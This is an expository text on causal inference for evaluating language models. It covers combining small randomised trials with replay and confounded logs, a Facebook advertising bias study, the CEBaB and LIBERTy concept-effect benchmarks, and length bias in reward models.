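- The trial is small. Chance picks the model, and people or tests score the output.
- Replay runs any model on stored contexts to get the text it would have written, but nobody scores that text.

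The argument needs five assumptions:

- A1, randomisation: in the trial, the choice of model carries no information about the user's hidden state.
- A2, valid replay: a replayed model writes each possible text as often as it would in live use, and writes nothing that could not have come up in the trial.
- A3, stable scoring: a person with a given context, text and hidden state gives the same scores on average in the log, in the trial, and in a world where everyone has to use one model.
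- A4, no influence of the user on the text: once the context and the model are fixed, the text does not depend on the user's hidden state.
- A5, same population: the contexts in the trial come from the population that the company cares about.

### The theorem and its proof

Let r(x, m) be the average score in the trial for text m in context x. Jin and Syrgkanis prove that

q(x, a) = the average of r(x, M) over the texts M that model a writes when replayed on context x,

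and that μ(a) is the average of q(x, a) over contexts. In the example, r is 0.6 for short summaries and 0.7 for long ones, and replay shows that A writes them in the ratio 80 to 20. Together these give the 0.62 calculated above. The proof has four steps.

1. By A1, the model tells us nothing about the user's hidden state, given the context. By A4, the text adds nothing once we know the model. The trial users who received a particular text are therefore a fair cross-section of everyone with that context, and r(x, m) averages over that cross-section.
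2. By A3, people would score the text in the same way if everyone had to use model a. So r(x, m) is also the average score the text would get in that world.
3. By A2, replay shows how often model a writes each text. Weighting r(x, m) by those frequencies gives q(x, a).
4. By A5, averaging q(x, a) over the trial's contexts gives μ(a).

None of the steps uses the log. It could not replace the trial in the first step, because the people who received short summaries in the log are not a representative sample, and 74% of them like short summaries. The approval rate in the log is 0.744 for short summaries and 0.748 for long ones. Combining these scores with replay puts B ahead by 0.0024 instead of 0.06. As with the router's log, more data would not remove the bias. Frauen and colleagues make the same point about judges that favour longer answers.

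For models that took part in the trial, the trial alone is enough for identification. Users were assigned at random, so the plain average of a model's scores estimates its value without bias. Jin and Syrgkanis write that identification requires both replay and the trial, but their theorem covers only models that took part in the trial. Replay makes the estimates more precise, because a rating of a short summary counts towards both models, whichever one wrote it. With 200 trial ratings in the example, the difference between the two plain averages has a standard error of 6.7 points. Estimating r for short and long summaries and weighting by the replayed frequencies reduces it to 4.0 points. The company would need 2.8 times as many ratings to get the same precision from plain averages.

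### Six ways to use the log

The log can reduce the noise further if the company accepts some bias. With 20 trial ratings, the estimate from trial and replay has a standard error of 12.7 points. The estimate that uses the log's scores is off by 5.8 points but has almost no noise, so it will usually be closer to the truth. With 200 ratings, the standard error of the trial and replay estimate falls to 4.0 points, and that estimate does better. The two are about equally accurate at 100 ratings.

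Jin and Syrgkanis compare six estimators that handle this trade-off differently. Each fits a formula that predicts the score from features of the context and the text.

| Estimator | Taken from the log | Taken from the trial |
|---|---|---|
| EXP-Only | Nothing | The whole fit |
| OBS-Only | The whole fit | Nothing |
| Representation-EXP | A short list of useful features | The fit on those features |
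| Grounded | A first prediction of the score | A correction to that prediction |
| CVCI | Part of the fit | The rest of the fit, and how much weight the log gets |
| CVCI-Residual | A first prediction, and part of the correction | The rest of the correction, and how much weight the log gets |

CVCI stands for cross-validated causal inference. It minimises

(1 − λ) × (squared error on the trial) + λ × (squared error on the log),

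plus a penalty on large coefficients. Setting λ to 0 gives EXP-Only, and setting it to 1 gives OBS-Only. To choose λ, the method leaves some models out of the trial data, fits the formula on the rest, and checks how well it predicts the average scores of the models left out.

For Grounded, Jin and Syrgkanis prove that the ideal correction never makes the prediction from the log worse. But a correction estimated from a few dozen ratings is noisy and can make the prediction worse. In *Safer causal inference*, Karlsson (2026) proposes an estimator for a related problem, adding outside data to a trial to estimate an average effect, and shows that it never performs worse than using the trial alone. Jin and Syrgkanis offer no such guarantee for their combined methods.

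### Results

Most of the comparisons use regret. Each estimator recommends a model for every test context, and its regret is the average gap in value between the best model and the recommended one.

In the semi-synthetic study, the contexts were real news articles, but the scores came from a known formula, so the true value of every model was known. Jin and Syrgkanis varied from 0 to 0.99 the probability that the user's hidden state decided the choice of model. With logs of 2,000 or 20,000 entries and trials of 20 or 100 ratings, this made 24 settings. CVCI had the lowest regret in 12 of them, EXP-Only in 5, OBS-Only in 4, Grounded in 2 and CVCI-Residual in 1. The lowest regret was never more than 0.0021 below the second lowest.

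Under strong confounding, a larger log did not help OBS-Only. With 100 trial ratings and the three highest levels of confounding, OBS-Only had lower regret than EXP-Only when the log had 2,000 entries, but higher regret when it had 20,000. EXP-Only ignores the log, so its regret was the same in both cases. The regret of OBS-Only must therefore have risen when the log grew tenfold, though the change was small (at least 0.0019).

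The summarisation benchmark used 48 difficult articles and 20 summarising systems. A language model judged each summary for faithfulness, coverage, clarity and conciseness, and four invented types of user gave these qualities different weights. The next table covers 48 settings, each repeated 30 times. Excess regret is the average percentage by which a method's regret exceeded that of the best method in the same setting.

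| Estimator | Average rank | Excess regret |
|---|---|---|
| CVCI | 2.04 | 4.8% |
| OBS-Only | 2.83 | 7.9% |
| EXP-Only | 2.90 | 8.8% |
| Grounded | 3.21 | 7.9% |
| CVCI-Residual | 4.40 | 24.0% |
| Representation-EXP | 5.62 | 77.6% |

With a log of 2,000 entries, the regret of EXP-Only fell from 0.0170 to 0.0121 as the trial grew from 20 ratings to 200, while CVCI and OBS-Only were at 0.0128 at both trial sizes. With the larger log, the regret of EXP-Only was 0.0140 with 20 ratings and 0.0118 with 200. EXP-Only doesn't use the log, so the difference between 0.0170 and 0.0140 is presumably due to chance, and it is bigger than most of the gaps between the leading methods. Each run had only about ten test articles. When Jin and Syrgkanis switched to a score that rewarded only near-perfect summaries, EXP-Only had a lower average regret than CVCI (0.0376 against 0.0423).

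The methods ranked differently at recommending a model for each article than at finding the model that is best on average. With 20,000 log entries and 100 to 800 trial ratings, Representation-EXP had the smallest typical error in the models' average values, at 0.020, compared with 0.048 for OBS-Only and CVCI and 0.084 for EXP-Only. Jin and Syrgkanis also tried a standard "doubly robust" correction, which adds back the prediction errors seen in the trial for each model. It reduced the error of OBS-Only to 0.039 but almost doubled that of EXP-Only, to 0.161. A trial of 100 ratings has only about five for each of 20 models, so the correction is very noisy.

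The coding benchmark used real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, with one stored patch from each coding agent. The score combined whether the patch fixed the issue with qualities such as its size and focus. When fixing the issue had no weight in the score, Representation-EXP had a regret 0.0039 lower than the better of OBS-Only and CVCI. When fixing the issue had full weight, the regret of Representation-EXP was 0.0415 higher. Its features came from patch statistics, which explained 35% of the variation in the score when fixing the issue had no weight and 8% when it had full weight. A company that uses this method relies on its features reflecting what its users care about.

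Jin and Syrgkanis point out that the summarisation and coding benchmarks do not test their theorem. Each benchmark has a single stored output for every pair of context and model, and the researchers created both the "log" and the "trial" by resampling those outputs under rules they chose. The semi-synthetic study measures the quantity in the theorem, but the assumptions hold there because the researchers built them in, so none of the three studies can show whether A1 to A5 are true of a real service. Jin and Syrgkanis recommend confirming any deployment decision with a live randomised trial.

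### Where the assumptions fail

A4 fails in most conversations because the user writes more than one message, and an expert may ask a sharper follow-up question than a beginner. The transcript then depends on the user's hidden state, even when the model and opening prompt are the same. The users who produced a trial's successful transcripts are no longer a representative sample, so the first step of the proof fails. Jin and Syrgkanis restrict their theorem to a single exchange for this reason.

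Replay also has difficulty with conversations, because a context stored halfway through a conversation with A contains A's earlier replies. Running B on it shows how B would continue A's conversation, which may be quite different from the one the user would have had with B from the start. Comparing plain averages from a randomized trial avoids both problems. If the company randomly assigns each user one model for the whole conversation, the difference in average final scores is still a valid estimate of the effect, and lacks only the precision that replay would have added.

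Other assumptions can fail even in a single exchange:

- Users who can see a model's name may rate it on its reputation, and they may mark down a slow model. Either would be a direct effect of A on Y, which the graph rules out.
- If a service gives the model a memory of past chats but the log doesn't store it, or if the provider has updated the model since, replay will produce different text from live use.
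- Long texts almost never repeat word for word, so the analyst has to predict r from similar texts, and the formula for doing so may be wrong.

### Advertising trials at Facebook

Jin and Syrgkanis leave the pairing of real logs with a trial in the same service to future work. Advertising already has many such pairs. In *Close Enough?*, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022) analysed 663 randomised comparisons at Facebook from 2019 and 2020, with 1,673 measured outcomes. They studied how advertisements affect people when a learned system decides who sees them, and no language model was involved. But because the true effect is known to within the error of a very large trial, their work shows how large the bias can be.

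Facebook randomly assigned users to a test group or a control group. The control group never saw the advertisement. People in the test group saw it if they visited the site and the advertisement won an automatic auction, which favours users whom Facebook expects to respond. In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw it. Those people would have bought more than the rest of the group even without the advertisement, since frequent visitors to Facebook are also more active elsewhere on the web.

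Gordon and colleagues imitated an advertiser who had not run a trial by setting the control group aside and comparing people in the test group who had seen the advertisement with those who had not. They adjusted for more than 5,000 features of each user, including age, interests, earlier purchases and Facebook's estimate of how likely the user was to respond. They used two methods, both with predictions from deep learning. Propensity score matching compares users who had a similar predicted chance of seeing the advertisement. Double machine learning also predicts the outcome and combines the two predictions.

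The results below are median lifts. Lift is the increase in the response rate as a percentage of what the rate would have been without the advertisement.

| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Propensity score matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle, such as adding an item to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

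Adjusting with double machine learning gave an estimate closer to the trial's result than the raw comparison did in about four cases out of five. But in 75% of the cases where the trial found a statistically significant effect, the adjusted estimate still differed significantly from the trial's.

The E-value formula gives a rough idea of how much confounding the 5,000 features missed. For late outcomes, the median lifts correspond to an adjusted risk ratio of 1.24 and a true one of 1.05, so the remaining confounding inflated the ratio by a factor of 1.18. To do that, a hidden cause linked equally strongly to the exposure and the outcome would need a risk ratio of at least 1.64 with each. For early outcomes, the minimum is 2.19. These numbers come from medians over many campaigns and include some estimation error, but they are a good reason not to assume that confounding this strong is unlikely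 after adjustment for many variables.

Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the statistical methods. Which advertisement wins an auction depends on the rival bids and on predictions that change from one auction to the next, and Facebook does not keep those details for later analysis. They think recording them would be too expensive for most platforms to justify.

The size of the bias may differ for language models. Facebook's system targets people who are likely to respond, which is an unusually strong form of selection, and the sample contains only large campaigns by advertisers who chose to experiment. People's reasons for choosing a chatbot may be less related to how they will rate it.

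### What a trial can reject

A small trial can also be used to check the log. In the summary example, A leads by ten points in the log but is actually six points behind, a difference of 16 points. With 200 trial ratings and a standard error of 6.7 points, an ordinary test at the 5% level would detect this difference about two times in three.

*When Is Causal Inference Possible?* (2025) proposes a test for unmeasured confounders that uses a trial and an observational dataset. The paper treats the assumption of no unmeasured confounding as reasonable if the test result is not significant. In the summary example, an analyst who followed that rule with the ordinary test would accept the log about one time in three and then choose the worse model.

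Comparing overall averages can also miss errors that cancel out. A log might overstate A's performance among students and B's among lawyers, yet agree with the trial on the average. *Falsification of Internal and External Validity in Observational Studies* (2023) describes a test that can reveal these errors by checking for differences across the recorded features. The test works even when the trial covers only part of the population, and it provides an explanation when it rejects a study.

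Very large samples cause the opposite problem. Some confounding is almost always present, so with enough data a yes-or-no test will reject a log whose bias is too small to matter. De Bartolomeis, Abad and colleagues (2023), in *Hidden yet quantifiable*, instead test whether the confounding is stronger than a chosen level, Γ. Γ is the largest factor by which knowing the hidden cause could raise or lower the odds of receiving the treatment. In the summary example, the odds of choosing A are 1 to 1 overall and 9 to 1 among readers who like short summaries, so Γ is 9.

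For any value of Γ, the log is compatible with a range of effects. If the trial's estimate falls clearly outside that range, the analyst can reject that value of Γ and every smaller one. The smallest value not rejected is a lower bound on the true strength of the confounding. In the example, with Γ = 1.5, A's advantage could be as low as about zero, which is still above the true value of −0.06. The range first includes −0.06 when Γ is about 1.9. Even an enormous trial would show only that the strength is at least about 1.9, although it is actually 9. The method assumes that the trial was properly randomised, that the log includes every kind of user in the trial, and that users with the same recorded features respond alike on average in both.

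Fawkes, O'Riordan and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Hardness of Validating Observational Studies with Experimental Data* that no upper bound can be placed on the log's error without further assumptions. They distinguish falsification tests from equivalence tests. In a falsification test, researchers look for evidence against the hypothesis that the log's error stays within set limits for every kind of user. In an equivalence test, they try to reject the hypothesis that the error exceeds those limits for at least one kind of user. Regulators use equivalence tests to decide whether a generic drug works as well as the branded one, and a company would need this kind of evidence before it could trust its log.

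They prove that no useful equivalence test exists for this problem. A test that wrongly approves a bad log at most 5% of the time will also approve a good log at most 5% of the time, so it does no better than approving 5% of logs at random. The proof starts with any case in which the log's error is within the limits and adds a tiny group of users for whom the error is large. If the group is one user in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 people has a 99% chance of including none of them. Because the group can be arbitrarily small, no test can tell the case with the group from the case without it.

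This result concerns claims about every kind of user. An ordinary confidence interval still limits the log's error on the average for the trial's population, but a company whose trial is precise enough for that hardly needs the log to estimate the average. It needs the log for smaller groups and for users the trial did not reach, and there it has to assume something about how the error varies between users. Fawkes and colleagues assume that the error changes smoothly, so that similar users have similar errors, and derive intervals for the true effect from that assumption. Grounded and CVCI-Residual also depend on an assumption about the error, because each allows only simple corrections to the log's prediction.

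### Tests that use several environments

A company that has run no trial may still have logs from several environments, such as countries or products. *Falsification of Unconfoundedness by Testing Independence of Causal Mechanisms* (2025) describes a test for such data. The test fits two models in each environment, one for how people come to receive the treatment and one for how the outcome depends on the treatment and the recorded features. It then checks whether the fitted parameters of the two models are related across environments. If the real mechanisms vary independently, a relation between the fitted parameters points to a hidden cause that affects both the treatment and the outcome.

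In the summary example, suppose the share of readers who like short summaries differs between countries. Where 30% of readers like them, A has 34% of the users and an approval rate of 0.75, and where 70% do, it has 66% of the users and an approval rate of 0.82. A's approval rate rises with its share of users, even though A writes the same summaries everywhere. With enough countries, the test could detect this.

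The test assumes that the mechanisms are independent, as do the multi-environment tests in Karlsson's dissertation. A company might promote A mainly in countries whose language A handles well. Popularity and approval would then rise together without any confounding, and the test would give a false positive. The test can also miss confounding that is the same everywhere. If half the readers in every country liked short summaries, the comparison from the log would be off by 16 points in every country, but there would be no variation for the test to detect.

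## How much a concept in a text changes a classifier's output

Restaurant reviews that complain about the waiter often complain about the food too. A classifier that predicts star ratings from the text will give most of them a low rating, even if the comments about service have no effect on its output. To measure that effect, a researcher needs two versions of a review that differ only in what they say about the service. Although nobody can repeat a real diner's evening with a better waiter, the researcher can rewrite the review and run the classifier on both versions.

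For *CEBaB*, Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022) paid crowdworkers to rewrite 2,299 reviews from the booking site OpenTable. For each edit, workers were told to make one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, make it negative or remove every sign of it, and to leave the rest of the review alone. With the originals, this made 15,089 texts. Five workers labelled each aspect of each text as positive, negative or unknown, and five rated the text from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most labellers agreed that the aspect now had the intended value.

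Each of these aspects is a concept, a property that a reader recognises in a text although it is not tied to any particular word. The concept effect is the change in the classifier's output when that property changes and everything else about the case stays the same.

### One review by hand

One of the toy reviews in the paper reads "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter", and has four stars. If the waiter becomes friendly, the rating rises to five. If the lobster becomes terrible and the waiter stays rude, it falls to two. These are effects on human ratings. For a classifier f, which gives a probability to each possible rating, Abraham and colleagues define the individual causal concept effect as

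(average of f over the texts this diner would write under do(C = c′)) − f(original text),

where C is the concept, c′ is its new value, and the circumstances of the visit stay fixed. In practice, they replace the first term with f(edited text).

The table gives invented outputs for a classifier with three classes. A simple way to estimate the effect without an edited text, shown in the last two rows, is to find another diner's review with the labels that the edited version would have. For the lobster review with a friendly waiter, that other review could be "Lovely room, great pizza and quick service".

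| | Negative | Neutral | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rude waiter | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Edited, friendly waiter | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Effect of the edit | −0.1 | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| The pizza review | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Effect estimated from the pizza review | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

The error of an explanation method is the distance between its estimate and the effect of the edit, averaged over all pairs of texts. Abraham and colleagues measure this distance in three ways. The ordinary straight-line distance, called L2, is √(0² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 0.14 here. The difference in size is the difference between the lengths of the two lists of numbers, 0.37 − 0.24 = 0.13. The cosine distance compares only direction. It is 0 for the same direction, 1 for unrelated directions and 2 for opposite ones, and here it is 0.02. The estimate from the pizza review therefore has almost the right direction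 but is too small.

### What a difference in means picks up

The simplest explanation method, CONEXP, subtracts the classifier's average output on reviews with bad service from its average on reviews with good service. Because it compares different visits, it has the same confounding problem as the router's log. A good restaurant tends to have both good cooks and good waiters, and the review text reflects both. The back-door path runs from service to restaurant quality, then to the food, the text and the prediction.

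The size of the error depends on how strongly the aspects are correlated. Abraham and colleagues trained BERT, a language model, to predict the five-star ratings. In the edited reviews, changing food from negative to positive raises BERT's predicted rating by 1.90 stars, and the same change for service raises it by 1.42. Suppose 80% of reviews with good service and 30% of those with bad service praise the food, and the rest complain about it. If the two effects add up, the difference in means for service will be 1.42 + (0.8 − 0.3) × 1.90 = 2.37 stars, which overstates the effect of service by two thirds.

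The same change in service shifts the human ratings by only 0.98 stars. An explanation of the classifier should still report 1.42, because it estimates the effect on the classifier's output, even where the classifier gives service more weight than people do.

Two of the six published methods in the comparison adjust for other concepts. S-Learner fits a regression that predicts the classifier's output from all four aspect labels, then changes one label and keeps the others fixed. CausaLM trains a second version of the language model to lose all information about one concept while keeping information about the concept most correlated with it. CONEXP, TCAV, ConceptSHAP and INLP make no adjustment. The last three work on the network's internal activations. TCAV measures how the output responds to a small step in the direction that represents the concept, ConceptSHAP divides the credit for the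 predictions among the concepts, and INLP deletes the concept.

The baseline is the matching method from the last rows of the table. Abraham and colleagues list it as having no control for confounders, but it does hold the measured concepts fixed, because a matched review agrees with the edited one on the other three aspects. Neither matching nor regression can control for the price of the meal or the reviewer's temper, which have no labels.

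### Most methods against the baseline

The table gives the errors for BERT with five-star ratings. Lower is better.

| Method | Adjusts for other aspects | Cosine | Size | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching baseline | By matching | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.81 |
| S-Learner | Yes | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| INLP | No | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| CONEXP | No | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| CausaLM | For one | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
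| TCAV | No | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| ConceptSHAP | No | 1.11 | 0.56 | 1.25 |
| Random guess | | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

No method estimated the size of the effects better than the baseline. INLP beat it on direction, but by less than the variation between training runs, and only S-Learner clearly beat it on L2. S-Learner's error was 0.08 or 0.09 lower than CONEXP's on all three measures, which suggests that adjusting for the other aspects helps. But CausaLM adjusts too and did worse than CONEXP. The comparison is uneven, because the baseline and S-Learner are given the change to estimate and use predicted labels for all four aspects, while CausaLM and INLP can only estimate the effect of removing a concept.

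The baseline's error of 0.81 is hardly better than that of a method that always predicts no effect. Such a method would have an L2 error equal to the average size of the true effects. This is roughly TCAV's 0.82, since TCAV's errors suggest that its estimates were tiny and pointed in unrelated directions. A matched review has the right labels, but it can also differ in length, vocabulary and enthusiasm, which adds noise. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, reduced this noise by averaging over ten matches instead of one. This lowered the baseline's error, averaged over five classifiers and all three distances, from 0.58 to 0.49.

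### What an editor cannot know

All these errors are distances from the effect of a human edit, and a human edit is only a guess at the counterfactual. By definition, the counterfactual is the review the same diner would have written after the same visit with a friendlier waiter. The editor has only the original review to go on, but a diner in a better mood might also have written more or forgiven the noise. As Gat and colleagues point out, nobody can produce a true counterfactual without knowing the whole process that generated the text.

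Some of the sample edits that Abraham and colleagues print change far more than one aspect. One pair is "We hated our afternoon at Shorebreak!" and "We loved our afternoon at Shorebreak!". Most labellers marked the ambiance as negative in the first and unknown in the second, so the pair counts as removing a complaint about ambiance. Its effect is four stars, while the average for that change is 0.91. In another pair, a worker replaced a remark that a place was a hotel restaurant with a complaint that it was extremely loud. The rating fell from three stars to one, but the edit had also removed the mention of the hotel.

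In 176 cases, two edits started from the same review with the same goal, which allows a rough check on this noise. Most of these pairs ended up within one star of each other. That is reassuring for averages, but less so for individual effects, because the average effect of service is also about one star. The check also can't detect an error that all editors share, such as a habit of changing as few words as possible.

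Gat and colleagues set a weaker requirement than estimating the exact effect. They call a method order-faithful if it ranks one concept change above another exactly when the true average effect of the first is larger. They prove that a method that uses only observed data cannot meet even this requirement. Their proof adds a hidden confounder that leaves the texts unchanged but, for some classifier, reverses the order of two effects. The method gives the same ranking with and without the confounder, so it must be wrong in one of the two cases. They also prove that methods based on approximate counterfactuals are always order-faithful if the classifier's expected output on the approximation equals its output under the real intervention. An actual rewrite may not meet that condition.

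On CEBaB, rewriting seemed to work very well. When Gat and colleagues had ChatGPT change the concept, with three examples in the prompt, the average error was 0.30, about half the matching baseline's. A small model trained on the human edits did slightly better, at 0.28. It is hard to tell from these numbers whether the rewriting models were estimating the true effects or had learned to edit the way crowdworkers do.

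### Texts with known causes

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) define the process that generates the texts, so they don't need a human editor. They specify a structural causal model with an equation for every concept, draw the noise terms at random, and have the language model GPT-4o write a text from the resulting values. GPT-4o also receives a persona, which supplies personal details, and a template based on the structure of a real text. The researchers record everything, so they can later change one value.

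One of their datasets imitates job applications. Race, gender and age are random, and the equations compute the other variables from them. Each equation rounds its result to the nearest whole number and keeps it within the variable's scale. Take a Hispanic woman between 33 and 44, whose codes are 1 for race, 1 for age and 0 for gender, and suppose her noise terms have the values in the table. To find what her application would have been if she were a man, the researchers follow the three steps that Pearl laid down for counterfactuals:

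1. Abduction fixes the background variables at the values they had in the original case. An analyst with real data would have to infer these, but here they are on file.
2. Action sets the chosen concept to its new value, so gender becomes 1.
3. Prediction recomputes every variable that depends on gender, directly or through others, with the old noise.

| Variable | Equation before rounding | Noise | As a woman | As a man |
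|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise | 0.4 | 1.2, bachelor's | 1.6, master's |
| Social status | 0.45 × education + 0.25 × age + noise | 0.3 | 1.0, medium | 1.45, medium |
| Experience | 0.5 × age + 0.3 × education + noise | 0.1 | 0.9, 6–10 years | 1.2, 6–10 years |
| Volunteering | 0.2 × education + 0.3 × status + noise | −0.1 | 0.4, no | 0.6, yes |
| Certificates | 0.15 × (education + experience) + noise | 0 | 0.3, no | 0.45, no |
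| Quality | 0.3 × (education + volunteering + certificates + experience) + noise | 0.4 | 1.0, potential hire | 1.6, recommended |

GPT-4o then writes the second application with the same persona and template. It uses greedy decoding (temperature zero), so random word choice adds no differences between the two versions. The reference effect is the difference between the classifier's outputs on the two texts. It is exact by definition because GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the text.

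This reference is a total effect, so it includes changes that come through the master's degree and the volunteering. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier treats equally qualified men and women differently needs the direct effect instead, with education and the other mediators held fixed. The auditor could calculate that from the same equations.

The reference also includes any other changes GPT-4o makes to the text. In one published pair, Toker and colleagues raised an applicant's social status from low to medium. Both versions describe a 41-year-old woman with nine years of experience in digital marketing, but the new one also mentions leading teams and a proven track record. A classifier that prefers the new version may be responding to the leadership claims. The benchmark defines this as part of the effect of status, although no equation links status to leadership. A temperature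 of zero prevents random variation, but a small change in the prompt can still lead GPT-4o to write different content.

### Explanation methods on LIBERTy

The benchmark has three datasets with different causal graphs.

| Dataset | What the classifier predicts | Source of the graph | Pairs | Words per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse interviews | Whether a nurse faces violence at work | A study of nurses in Minnesota | 1,317 | 351 |
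| Medical posts | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Medical literature on symptoms | 932 | 311 |
| Job applications | Quality of the applicant | US labour statistics | 998 | 313 |

Toker and colleagues tested explanation methods on five models. They trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small Qwen-2.5 on the texts, and only prompted Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o. They scored each method on its error distance, which is the mean of CEBaB's three distance measures, and on order-faithfulness, which they turned from a yes-or-no condition into a number.

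Order-faithfulness compares the effects of two concept changes on one text. For each class, it subtracts one reference effect from the other and does the same with the method's two estimates. The score is the share of classes in which the two differences have the same sign. If the reference differences are −0.05, −0.22 and +0.27, and the method's are +0.02, −0.10 and +0.08, two of three signs agree and the score is 0.67. A method that guessed the signs would average about 0.5, ignoring ties. The measure suits methods whose scores have no natural unit.

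| Method | How it works | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT Match | Finds similar texts using a DeBERTa trained on the task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| ConVecs | Finds texts with similar predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Approx | Finds texts with the same predicted concepts | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ST Match | Finds similar texts using a general sentence model | 0.49 | 0.65 |
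| PT Match | Finds similar texts using DeBERTa before task training | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| CF Gen | Has Gemini-1.5-Pro rewrite the text | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE | Deletes the concept inside the network (medical posts only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

The best method, FT Match, still gets the sign of an effect wrong about a quarter of the time. Its lead is largest when the model being explained is, like FT Match itself, a DeBERTa trained on the task, where its error is 0.16. On GPT-4o its error is 0.48, compared with 0.52 for ConVecs, so it would offer little advantage to someone explaining a large commercial model.

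Rewriting by a language model, the most accurate approach on CEBaB, came second to last. The choice of prompt explains little of this. Toker and colleagues say they used the best of four prompts, but in their trial on job applications, a prompt that listed every concept had an error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for the one they chose. Both errors are much higher than FT Match's.

Their explanation is that people and language models edit in the same minimal way, so CEBaB rewards a method for imitating an editor, whereas LIBERTy requires it to reflect the process that generated the text. This is plausible for gender in the job applications, because a rewriting model has no information about the invented population, in which a man would probably have had more education. But on the medical posts, five of the seven symptoms affect only the text, so a rewrite has few effects on other concepts to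 miss, yet rewriting had its largest error there (0.67). Approx also holds all the other concepts fixed, including mediators, and still did better than rewriting on all three datasets. Much of the gap may therefore come from wording, since GPT-4o writes both the reference texts and the texts available for matching, while Gemini edits an existing text. Machine rewrites can also make unrequested changes, which is also a problem when researchers use them to test reward models.

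### Sensitivity to race, gender and age

The same pairs of texts show how much a concept changes each model's output. Toker and colleagues add up the absolute changes in the class probabilities for each pair, then average these sums over the texts. They compare this average with the effect that the same change in the concept has on the label in their equations.

| Concept changed | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1 | Qwen-2.5 | Effect on the label |
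|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applications: race | 0.417 | 0.374 | 0.522 | 0.636 |
| Applications: gender | 0.208 | 0.283 | 0.361 | 0.369 |
| Applications: age | 0.355 | 0.397 | 0.503 | 0.913 |
| Applications: experience | 0.727 | 0.381 | 0.756 | 0.866 |
| Nurses: race | 0.724 | 0.224 | 0.691 | 0.484 |
| Nurses: gender | 0.594 | 0.227 | 1.314 | 1.271 |
| Nurses: age | 0.300 | 0.226 | 1.045 | 1.154 |
| Nurses: department | 1.203 | 0.227 | 1.308 | 1.232 |

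The study concludes that proprietary models react much less to demographic concepts, probably because developers trained them to. GPT-4o's figures for the applications are low even though the prompt told it to use demographic information as well as professional details. But GPT-4o is the only proprietary model tested, it dates from 2024, and its sensitivity to certificates, at 0.227, is about as low as its sensitivity to gender. Llama, whose weights are public, has nearly the same low value for every concept in the nurse interviews, including department, so it seems to react weakly to all of them. Neither model was trained on these texts, so there is no reason to expect either to match the effects in the equations.

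In the nurse interviews, race affects GPT-4o's output much more than it affects the label. The equations suggest that department may be the reason. Race shifts a nurse's department by up to 1.2 steps on the scale and gender shifts it by 0.5, while age has no effect on it. GPT-4o is very sensitive to department, and its sensitivities to race, gender and age follow the same order. It may be responding mostly to the emergency ward and hardly at all to the nurse's race. The total effect can't separate the response to race from the response to department, but new texts with the department held fixed could.

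Absolute changes also never cancel out, so any drift in wording between two texts counts as sensitivity. A null test would show how much of Llama's 0.22 is drift. For example, a researcher could change a detail in the prompt that has no bearing on the label, such as a hobby, and measure the effect on the output in the same way.

For GPT-4o on the job applications, the three concepts with the largest average effects were experience, education and race. FT Match, the best explanation method, ranked education, experience and age as the top three, so an auditor who relied on it would have missed that race belonged among them.

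### A known answer for an invented population

LIBERTy's ground truth holds only for synthetic text generated from a causal graph that the researchers chose. Real applicants' education does not follow a formula, and GPT-4o may express social status in ways that no person would. Toker and colleagues had 13 graduates read a sample of the texts. The readers found 94% of the intended concept values in the texts, but only 85% in the job applications. They rated the pairs 4.4 out of 5 for how much both texts seemed to come from the same person in two versions of the world.

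The researchers mainly reply that the graph doesn't have to be true. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the classifier does, and a classifier can rely on real causes, invented ones or accidental correlations. They add that language models write a growing share of the text that classifiers process. The reply works for the effects themselves, because the difference between a classifier's outputs on two texts is a fact about that classifier, whatever the labour market is like.

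It is less convincing for the ranking of explanation methods, which is what people will take from the benchmark. Rewriting beat matching on CEBaB but lost to it on LIBERTy, so the ranking depends on how the reference texts were made. *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) already uses the medical posts, alongside film reviews and Reddit data. Agreement across such different sources would be better evidence than a high score on any one.

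LIBERTy also leaves out unmeasured confounders, which make real text hard to study. Toker and colleagues draw the persona and template at random, independently of the concepts, so no hidden trait of the writer influences both the concepts and the style. Every concept has a label, and the matching methods can predict those labels with 90 to 96% accuracy. A high score on LIBERTy therefore shows that a method works when nothing important is missing from the data. CEBaB's original reviews come from real diners with unrecorded moods and habits, but its reference effects are approximate, unlike LIBERTy's.

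Because the reference effects are built into its data, LIBERTy could also test how well matching methods work when a variable is missing. A researcher could withhold education from the methods and use them to estimate the effect of experience. Education influences both experience and the rest of the application, so it would then be an unmeasured confounder. The reference effects would stay the same, so any increase in error would show how much omitting education worsens the estimates.

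## Whether a reward model prefers longer answers

A reward model is a language model that developers train to score answers. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number, which should be higher for answers people would like more. Developers then train a chatbot to write answers that score well. If the reward model scores answers higher just for being longer, the chatbot learns to pad its answers.

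The training data are pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a record of which one a person chose. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, set out the usual method, which minimises the average of

−log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected answer), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)).

The function σ turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person picks the first answer, so if the first answer leads by one point, that probability is 73%. Statisticians call this the Bradley–Terry model.

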